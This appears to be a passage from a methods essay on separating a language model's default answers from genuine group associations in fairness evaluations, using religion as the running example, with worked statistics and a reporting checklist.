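Other researchers offer "unknown" as an answer but discard it before calculating the score. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) compared what six models say about groups with how they act when playing members of those groups. It tested gender, race and politics, though the method would also work for religion.

In the direct version, the model read a scenario, such as a flood warning, in which someone had decided to evacuate. It then chose the person's most likely gender from a list that included "unknown". In the other version, the model invented 100 personas for each gender and decided, as each persona, whether to evacuate. Both versions used the demographic parity difference, the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. For the direct version, the researchers excluded "unknown" replies.

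Suppose that 294 of 300 direct replies are "unknown", five are "female" and one is "male". Excluding the abstentions leaves six replies, of which 83% are "female" and 0% are "non-binary", a difference of 83 points. Including them reduces the difference to under two points. A model that answered "female" 250 times and "male" 50 times would also score 83 points with abstentions excluded. Excluding them therefore hides the most important difference between the two models, that the first almost always declines to guess. If all 300 replies are "unknown", excluding them leaves nothing to score.

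Li, Shirado and Das conclude that more advanced models show less bias in direct answers and more in simulated actions. Some of that contrast may come from the test format, because a model can decline to answer the direct question but a persona must either evacuate or stay. However, the format can't explain why personas from different groups decide differently. The researchers also compared the gaps between personas with those in studies of real people. The personas' gaps mostly ran in the same direction but were much larger, as with the religious personas that Amidei and colleagues studied.

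A default can also hide associations in the persona test, for instance if the model has every persona evacuate. The researchers ran simpler versions without detailed personas, but these still stated the group. A persona with no stated gender, race or politics would show the default decision and which groups' decisions differ from it.

Studies can easily report abstentions separately. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) does this in a test of models that grade other models' answers to questions about images. When the graders could reply "N/A", the paper left those replies out of the score but reported their share. GPT-5 mini abstained nearly 50% of the time on one group of tests, and when it did give a grade, its reliability was as poor as before. Readers needed both the score and the abstention rate to see this.

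### The order and wording of the answers

A model may also choose an answer because of its position or wording. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied this in GPT-3, an older model, by giving it a few solved examples followed by a new case. With one set of four film-review examples, changing only their order moved accuracy from 54% to 93%.

"Calibrate Before Use" found that GPT-3 tended to favour the answer that was most frequent among the examples in its prompt, the answer nearest the end, and words that are common in its training text. In a task with 14 equally frequent categories, it answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist". On a question about religion, the preference for common words would probably favour "Christian" over the much rarer "unaffiliated".

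Later models had similar problems. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that position, labels and order all affected GPT-4's verdicts on debates. BBQ helps to even out such effects by varying the order of the two groups and the wording of "unknown", but a fixed list of religions, like the one in Wang and colleagues' profiles, doesn't even them out.

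One remedy is to rotate the options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes CircularEval, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation. With three options, random guessing would succeed once in 27 attempts. A question about an unspecified person's religion has no correct answer, so researchers should average the model's choices across the rotations. Suppose a model chooses "unaffiliated" 80% of the time when it is the last of six options and 20% of the time in any other position. The average is 30%, but a study that always listed "unaffiliated" last would report a strong secular default.

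### Dividing out the default

Rotation doesn't remove a preference for particular words. Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration to correct for it. They replaced the case in the prompt with a content-free input, such as an empty string or "N/A", and recorded the probability of each answer. In one prompt about film reviews, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for the input "N/A". They then divided each answer's probability for the real case by its probability for the content-free input. The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

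Here is an invented example for religion. The last column rescales the ratios so that they add up to 1. (The original method rescales with a different function, which changes the exact values but not their order.)

| Answer | Empty input | Group named | Ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Christian | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 0.56 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

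The most likely answer for this group is "unaffiliated" before the correction and "Christian" after it. The correction removes the model's default to "unaffiliated" but keeps the effect of naming the group, which made "Christian" more likely and the other two answers less likely.

Users would still see this model make 60% of the group unaffiliated, and reporting only the corrected figure of 28% would hide this. The method also assumes that an empty input should give equal probabilities. That makes sense for film reviews when half are positive, but religions are not equally common in any country.

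The correction can also exaggerate rare answers. Suppose the empty input gives unaffiliated 0.70, Christian 0.299 and Jain 0.001, and naming a group changes these to 0.60, 0.396 and 0.004. The corrected probability of "Jain" is 65%, even though the model would give that answer only four times in 1,000. If researchers estimate the probabilities by counting replies, they must divide by zero for any answer that never appears with the empty input.

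The empty input may not be neutral either. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model leaned towards "yes", probably because the two matched. On a form that asks for someone's religion, "N/A" could similarly suggest that the person has none. The calibration would then overestimate the model's default towards "unaffiliated" and correct too much.

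An unspecified prompt, such as one about "an accountant", avoids this problem. Dividing by the answers to that prompt rather than to an empty string keeps the occupation, setting and list of options the same, so the ratio reflects only the effect of naming the group. The model may still assume a religion for the accountant, as it can with any control that leaves the identity out.

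## How to test for a default and report it in a fairness evaluation

Dividing a group's rate of giving an answer by the rate for a prompt that specifies no group makes sense only if that prompt gives a reliable default rate, and a single wording seldom does. A fuller test has seven steps, each of which should give different results for a default than for an association.

| Step | A default predicts | An association predicts |
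|---|---|---|
| Reword the unspecified prompt | The same answer leads in most wordings | The gap between the group and the control keeps its direction in most wordings |
| Compare many groups | Every group gets about the control rate | A few groups differ from the control and from the rest |
| Add invented groups | Real groups get the same rate as invented ones | The real group differs from the invented ones |
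| Ask for free text as well as a choice from a list | The answer stays common for everyone, unless the list produced it | The gap between groups survives the change of format |
| Count "no religion" and "unknown" separately | The mix of labels is the same for every group | Naming the group changes the mix |
| Add detail step by step | The rate stays flat until a detail bears on religion | The rate moves when the prompt first names or suggests the group |
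| Reverse the question | Told "atheist", the model names the people it names anyway | It names the group more often than it otherwise would |

None of the studies described so far takes all seven steps. Researchers have used most of the steps separately, though usually to study politics, nationality or gender.

### Rewording the prompt that names no group

In a test of occupations, the unspecified prompt could ask for the religion of "a person", "somebody" or "a character in a short story", and it could ask for a paragraph or a completed form. Each version needs a matching prompt that adds only the occupation, such as "a character in a short story who is a software engineer".

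An average over several wordings can hide how much the wording matters. A default rate of 80% over ten wordings could mean that each one produces "agnostic" 80% of the time, or that eight always produce it and two never do. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in February 2026, gives a similar example from puzzles. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions. On questions about tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical fallacies, more of the variation came from different attempts at the same question.

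NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions of that kind. The same distinction applies to a default. A study can estimate the default quite precisely for the ten wordings it tests, but users will type others, and an estimate meant to cover those as well needs a wider interval.

In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) used a control without an identity and then checked it against two more. They asked GPT-4o to rate its agreement with six statements typical of Republicans and six typical of Democrats, from −3 ("strongly disagree") to +3 ("strongly agree"). They asked about each statement 100 times with no identity in the prompt, and again after telling the model that it was a Republican or a Democrat.

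| Identity in the prompt | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | +2.43 |
| Republican | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | +2.84 |

The prompts in the further controls gave the model the identity of a "human" or a "political independent". Both identities produced the same preference for Democratic statements, so the preference doesn't depend on leaving the identity blank.

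Dong and colleagues define bias as the shift from the baseline. By that measure, the Republican identity raised agreement with Republican statements by 2.43 points, while the Democratic identity raised agreement with Democratic statements by only 0.41. But the scale ends at 3, so the Democratic shift could not have exceeded 0.57. The same ceiling problem made associations hard to detect in claude-3.5-sonnet's personas. The baseline may also reflect a default identity. If GPT-4o already answers much like a Democrat, telling it to be one won't change its answers much.

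Rewording a question can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) measured which of two countries a model sides with in a dispute. Bladon and Bent tried three alternative wordings on two models. None reversed the result, but its strength varied by about 30%.

Researchers should also check whether one wording has a large effect on the average. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) runs a similar check by repeating its analysis with each baseline run left out in turn. If four wordings average 82% and dropping one raises the average to 95%, the dropped wording gave only 43%, and the researchers should find out why.

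### Many groups, and some that don't exist

If a model describes 82% of unspecified people as agnostic but only 60% of plumbers, the difference may not be specific to plumbers. Farmers, teachers and pilots might also come out at 60%, because mentioning any occupation leads the model to describe a more specific person. A study therefore needs at least a dozen groups, including some that nobody expects to be linked with religion.

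It also helps to run a comparison that should show no bias. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 24 models' refusals to help people gain power, or take it from others, depend on which countries the two sides come from. When the countries were on opposite sides of the rivalry between the United States and China, the models' tendency to favour one side exceeded chance by 0.14, on a measure where 1 would mean that every change in the verdict went the same way. When the researchers swapped two neutral countries, the excess was −0.004. If the neutral swap had also given 0.14, the bias would have come from the method.

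For tests that read off a model's probabilities, each comparison also needs the opposite attribute. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, show why with a small Llama model. They measured the average log-probability of each piece of text in "are good at math" after "Boys" (−3.15) and after "Girls" (−2.82). The phrase is likelier after "Girls", which suggests that the model links girls with being good at maths. But "are bad at math" is also likelier after "Girls" (−2.78, against −3.26 for boys). The model simply gives higher probabilities to both phrases when the sentence is about girls. Subtracting one gap from the other removes that general preference:

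(−3.15 + 2.82) − (−3.26 + 2.78) = +0.15

The result is a slight link between boys and being good at maths, the opposite of the first pair's result. Depending on the model and language, 17% to 30% of the stereotypes tested gave contradictory results like this. A test of religion should therefore pair "is an atheist" with "believes in God" for every group.

Invented groups serve as placebos, as they long have in surveys of people. Inter Press Service (2007) reported that Hungarians strongly opposed the presence of "Piresians", an ethnic group that the research institute Tárki had made up to test xenophobia. Nobody could have known anything about Piresians, so the answers must have reflected a general attitude to foreigners.

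An invented group shows how much a model's answers change when a prompt names any group at all. Suppose a model describes 82% of people as agnostic when the prompt gives no nationality, 58% when it says they are Peruvian, and 60% when it says they are from Terluna, a country that doesn't exist. Stating any nationality then accounts for 22 of the 24 points between Peruvians and people with no stated nationality, and naming Peru in particular accounts for only two.

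The invented names have to be neutral, which is hard to achieve. Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries in their disputes with eight fictional ones. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, sided most with Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and least with Bretherland, which sounds English. The French model Mistral favoured Bretherland most. Another name on their list, Al-Nuriyah, would not work as a placebo in a test of religion because it sounds Arabic and so suggests Islam. Four of their names, including Terluna and Voskara, were not meant to suggest any identity, but researchers should still use several names and ask the model what it associates with each one.

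A real trait with no obvious connection to religion, such as being left-handed, is more practical than an invented occupation, because the model may respond that the invented word doesn't exist.

### Free text, lists and "unknown"

Lists of options make answers easy to count, and a well-designed list can help separate a default from a stereotype. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the model estimates a characteristic of a group, but the control prompt doesn't identify the group. Two of the four options fit the group's stereotype and two don't, and one option in each pair is typical of people in general. A model that only favours common characteristics will choose a common one with or without the group's name, whereas a stereotype appears as a switch to a stereotypical option when the prompt names the group.

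Evaluators should also ask the model the same questions without a list, because the format can change the result a great deal. When Bladon and Bent made Qwen 2.5 choose a country immediately, its odds of favouring China were about 18 to 1. When it first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, the odds fell to 2.3 to 1, and its final choices were almost evenly split. The preference had the same direction in both formats for six of the seven models, and the seventh was close to neutral in both. So the forced choice showed the direction of a preference fairly well but its size poorly.

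Researchers should also check that the list captures the answers. GLM 4, another Chinese model, starts its answers with a line break, so both options had almost no probability of being the first symbol, which looked like a refusal. When Bladon and Bent supplied the line break, the model chose an option almost every time. A study of religion that read only the first symbol could wrongly report that the model abstained.

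Sorting free-text answers into categories can itself create a default. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, sorted free-text answers but also compared the texts in several other ways, and were more confident in a result when the measures agreed. For religion, reasonable categories would be each named religion, "atheist", "agnostic", "nothing in particular", "spiritual", "unknown", no mention of religion, and refusal. Whoever assigns the categories shouldn't see which group the prompt named, since someone who expects engineers to be irreligious may read an ambiguous answer that way.

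Refusals need their own category because replacing them can remove a finding. Dong and colleagues ran extra prompts to replace the 1–2% of answers that were refusals. Replacing so few answers hardly matters, and they acknowledge that refusals might reflect values. But if a model refused 40% of prompts about Muslims and 2% of prompts about everyone else, replacing the refusals would remove the largest difference in the study.

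### Adding detail one step at a time

Researchers can test how firm a default is by starting with "a person" and adding an age, a home town, an occupation, some opinions and finally a habit such as going to church. After each addition, they ask the model for the person's religion. If the model still answers "agnostic" for a regular churchgoer, the default is strong enough to override evidence. If the answer changes when the occupation is added, the change may reflect an association between occupation and religion.

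Each step should add only one detail to the prompt. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the prompt that gave GPT-4o a Republican identity also said that the government should provide fewer services. When they used only the label or only the opinion, the shifts went in the same direction but were much smaller. A prompt that adds both can't show how much of the shift comes from the word "Republican".

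Who writes a persona's details also matters. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, built American personas with four levels of detail. The first level contained only census facts, such as age, sex, race and state. At the second, a model chose attributes such as income and occupation from fixed categories. At the third, it added subjective traits such as politics, and at the fourth, it wrote a free-form description. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them in a simulated 2024 presidential election, the results shifted left as the model-written detail increased, until the Democrats won every state.

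One sample persona is a 27-year-old data analyst in Manhattan who is a liberal, a Democrat and an atheist. If a model fills in a persona's politics and then its religion, the answer about religion may only reflect the politics the model generated. In a test for defaults, the persona's other details should come from the researchers or from real survey respondents.

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) finds that generic personas with no features produced preferences very similar to those of detailed personas, as we would expect if the model had a strong default.

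If describing respondents from a group barely changes a model's score for that group, the model does not necessarily answer like that group by default. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), Llama-2-13B answered survey questions with and without a description of the respondent. For atheists, the description raised the model's agreement with the real answers only from 0.363 to 0.367, compared with 0.275 for random guessing. The scores for people in their twenties and people over 60 also barely changed, so the descriptions seem to have had little effect for most respondents, not just atheists.

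### Which people does the model name when told "atheist"?

The last step is to reverse the prompt by telling the model that a person is an atheist and asking for the person's occupation, rather than giving an occupation and asking for a religion. As a control, the evaluator asks for a person's occupation without stating a religion.

If a model's answers were perfectly consistent, the two directions would agree. Write g for the group, a for the answer about religion, and u for a prompt that specifies neither. By Bayes' rule,

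P(g | a) / P(g | u) = P(a | g) / P(a | u)

For example, if engineers are 1.5 times as likely as unspecified people to be atheists, atheists should be 1.5 times as likely as unspecified people to be engineers. A model's answers don't have to follow this rule, so the two ratios may differ. A model might describe nearly every engineer as agnostic, as it does everyone else, yet choose "scientist" whenever a prompt mentions an atheist.

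Reversing the question is especially useful when a default makes the answers too uniform to show an association. Claude-3.5-sonnet made nearly all of its questionnaire personas agnostic. If a prompt instead stated that a person was agnostic and asked for their occupation, the answers would probably vary and could show a link between religion and occupation.

Published tests of this kind mostly use language and names. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), Claude Haiku read sentences in African American English or standard American English and gave the speaker a name. It chose names such as Jamal and Tyrone only for speakers of African American English. *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (2024) had models invent characters for given names, then tested whether the descriptions revealed the name's group. Llama 3 70B's descriptions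 revealed the ethnicity 30.6% of the time, compared with 5% by chance, even though the prompt told the model to avoid stereotypes.

As with the Christian and atheist accountants, the reversed test needs other labels for comparison, such as "Christian", "Hindu" and "no particular religion". If the model makes all of these people philosophers or teachers too, its answer for the atheist has little to do with atheism.

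A link that appears in both directions may still be false. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models predicted social groups would interpret a stimulus with how people actually interpreted it. The paper calls the predicted differences between groups "stereotype hallucination" because they had so little basis in people's actual interpretations.

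### A regression that separates the group from the wording

With many groups and wordings, a regression is easier to read than dozens of separate comparisons:

logit P(answer) = a + b(group) + c(wording)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so 50% becomes 0 and 82% becomes 1.52. The terms have the following meanings:

- a is the default, the logit for a prompt of average wording that names no group.
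- b(group) is the association, the amount that naming the group adds to or subtracts from the default. It is zero for the unspecified prompt, and raising e to the power of b gives the odds ratio.
- c(wording) is the amount by which a particular wording raises or lowers the answer for everyone.

The term a measures a default only if the unspecified prompt is the baseline. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) fitted a similar model to Claude 2.0's answers on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Their baseline was a 60-year-old white man. Claude 2.0 favoured Black applicants over white ones, but every prompt indicated the applicant's age, race and gender, so the results can't show how Claude 2.0 would treat an applicant if the prompt didn't indicate their race.

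The equation assumes that each wording has the same effect on every group, which may not be true. For example, a short-story prompt could make the model choose a more colourful religion for a sailor but not for a dentist. Adding a term, d(group, wording), would capture such differences. Tamkin and colleagues included terms like this for their decision questions. If these terms are large, a single odds ratio for the group isn't a good summary.

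Replies to the same prompt also tend to be similar, as with the repeated names in the profile study. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for testing which brands models recommend, accounts for this with random effects, which treat the prompts as a sample from all those the researchers could have written. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) does the same for sentence templates and for the words that describe character. Martorell and colleagues also let the effect of nationality vary by model.

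A simpler method often works too. Tamkin and colleagues asked every question with every combination of traits, so they could subtract the baseline's score from a group's score on each question and average the differences. This gave nearly the same results as the regression. When all the replies about a group give the same answer, the regression's estimate of b has no upper limit, so the raw counts are more informative.

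### An invented example with engineers and nurses

Suppose researchers ask a model for the religion of a software engineer, a nurse and a person with no stated occupation, and collect 200 replies for each. All the figures below are invented.

| Person | Agnostic replies | Odds | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation unstated | 164 (82%) | 4.56 | 1 | |
| Software engineer | 170 (85%) | 5.67 | 1.24 | 0.73 to 2.11 |
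| Nurse | 110 (55%) | 1.22 | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.42 |

The interval for the engineers comes from the four counts behind their odds ratio:

ln(1.24) ± 1.96 × √(1/170 + 1/30 + 1/164 + 1/36)

This gives −0.31 to 0.75, and raising e to those powers gives 0.73 to 2.11. In the regression, a is 1.52, b(engineer) is 0.22 and b(nurse) is −1.32.

The model makes 85% of software engineers agnostic, but it does almost the same for people with no stated occupation, so this figure shows no association, even though it is the most quotable. There is an association for nurses, although their figure is less striking. Naming that occupation cuts the odds of "agnostic" by nearly three-quarters.

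The odds of "agnostic" are 4.6 times as high for engineers as for nurses. On the logit scale, about six-sevenths of that gap comes from the nurses, whose odds are lower than the control's. Without the control, the researchers would probably have reported the gap as a link between engineers and irreligion.

The engineers' interval includes an odds ratio of 1, but it also includes 2, so the study hasn't ruled out a moderate link. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 82% and 85%, the researchers would need about 2,400 replies per condition.

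These intervals are calculated as if every reply were independent. If the 200 replies came from ten wordings with 20 replies each, and replies to the same wording had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide only as much information as about 69 independent replies. In the worst case, where a wording affects each group differently, the interval for nurses would widen to between 0.12 and 0.58, which would still show an association. The interval for engineers would widen to between 0.5 and 3.1.

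The figure for nurses may be low because the model links nursing with faith, or because it assumes that a nurse is a woman. GPT-4o-mini made women unaffiliated much less often than men. Adding "a woman" and "a man" to the comparison would show how much of the drop could come from gender. Adding other groups would help too. If teachers, plumbers and left-handed people all came out near 55%, the low figure wouldn't be specific to nurses, and engineers would be the unusual group.

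### Which target is fair?

All three rates in the example are far above the 6% of US adults who call themselves agnostic. The model treats engineers like people with no stated occupation, but it almost certainly describes both groups inaccurately. Whether this is unfair, and to whom, depends on what the model is for.

In decisions about loans or jobs, the applicants are the people at risk, and their religion should make no difference, so equal treatment is an appropriate target. A model meets that target if it gives the same answer for a Hindu applicant as for an otherwise identical atheist.

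When a model describes people, however, equal treatment isn't enough. A model that makes everyone agnostic treats every group identically and leaves no believers. Measures of association give this model a perfect score. One such measure, which Stepanova and colleagues propose for their pairs of attributes, is the mutual information between group and answer:

I = (1/K) Σ [q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

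K is the number of groups, q is the share of a group that gets the answer, and p is the average of those shares. For the invented engineers and nurses, I is 0.08. If the model made everyone in both groups agnostic, I would be 0, the ideal score, even though there would no longer be any nurses with a religion.

Amidei and colleagues found no Muslims or Jews among the personas that five models wrote from personality questionnaires. In stories or teaching materials, such a default harms believers, who seldom see people like themselves, and readers who know a community only from what they read. The target should apply to a large set of stories, because no single story has to include a believer. A publisher might reasonably want more religious variety than the population has.

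For synthetic survey samples, the strongest case is for matching the real population. A bad sample harms the people affected by decisions based on it. For example, a hospital might simulate its patients to decide how many chaplains it needs. If the model makes 82% of them agnostic, religious patients may be left without a chaplain. Equal treatment would be a poor target because real groups differ. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) makes a similar point about gender. About 90% of the chief executives of the largest American companies are men, so a simulation that avoids the stereotype may become less accurate.

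Matching the population can also reproduce stereotypes. A model could reach the right national share of unaffiliated people by making every young adult unaffiliated and every pensioner Christian. Matching each age group's share would fix that, but the characters could still be caricatures. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared the answers of models playing 16 American identities with those of 3,200 people. The models often understated the differences within a group. For some identities, they sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. The study didn't include religious identities, but a simulated Baptist could have the same problem. A correct percentage of Baptists wouldn't reveal it.

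Researchers can also compare a model's output with more than one population. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) shows that the distance between a set of Korean personas and the real population depends on the month of the official statistics and on how those statistics define a resident. For religion, the country matters even more. *Who Should Be Generated?* sets a target for the unaffiliated in Brazil that is less than half the US target. It fixes its targets in advance so that researchers can't choose whichever reference makes a model look best.

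Researchers sometimes correct a sample afterwards by giving more weight to the groups it underrepresents. This can reduce a surplus of agnostics, but it can't add Muslims to a sample that has none.

With a real user, the best target is usually for the model to abstain from guessing the user's religion. A wrong guess can offend the user or lead to unsuitable advice, and a correct one can expose something the user had chosen not to mention. Basing guesses on population figures would not solve this. A model that guessed "Christian" for every American would be wrong more than a third of the time, and one that guessed at random in proportion to the population would be wrong even more often. The model can ask when it needs to know. It should also abstain equally often across groups, since a model that guesses only when a user has an Arabic name is treating those users differently.

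Training a model never to guess a religion would protect its users, but it would also make the model useless for synthetic surveys, because a column of "unknown" gives no information about the population. It therefore makes little sense to give a model one fairness score for both uses.

Advice is harder to evaluate, because a secular answer doesn't guess anyone's religion. The survey in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* suggests that models could aim to mention religion about as often as people expect. When religion is clearly relevant to the question, Wingate's proposed one-sentence offer is a reasonable compromise.

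### What a study should report

In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from 2026, the institute observes that consistent practices for AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), which finds that the way a prompt states an identity can significantly change the results, stresses that researchers should document and justify their wording. For a study of religion, readers would need at least the following:

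- The exact model version, its settings, the language and the country in the prompt, if any.
- Every wording with the group named and with it left out, and the number of replies to each.
- The raw count of each answer for each group, with atheists, agnostics, "nothing in particular", "unknown", refusals and replies that don't mention religion in separate columns.
- The rules for sorting free text, with examples of ambiguous replies.
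- The default rate and its range across wordings.
- The odds ratio between each group and the control, with an interval that allows for repeated replies to the same prompt.
- The results for invented or irrelevant groups, including any that moved unexpectedly.
- How far the answer could still have risen, so that readers don't take a ceiling for a lack of association.
- The intended use, the fairness target and the reason for choosing it, with the source and date of any population figures.

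A study's summary should give the default next to any figure for a group. If it says only that "the model made 85% of software engineers agnostic", readers may wrongly conclude that the occupation explains most of that figure. Adding "compared with 82% of people with no stated occupation" takes only a few words and helps prevent that mistake.
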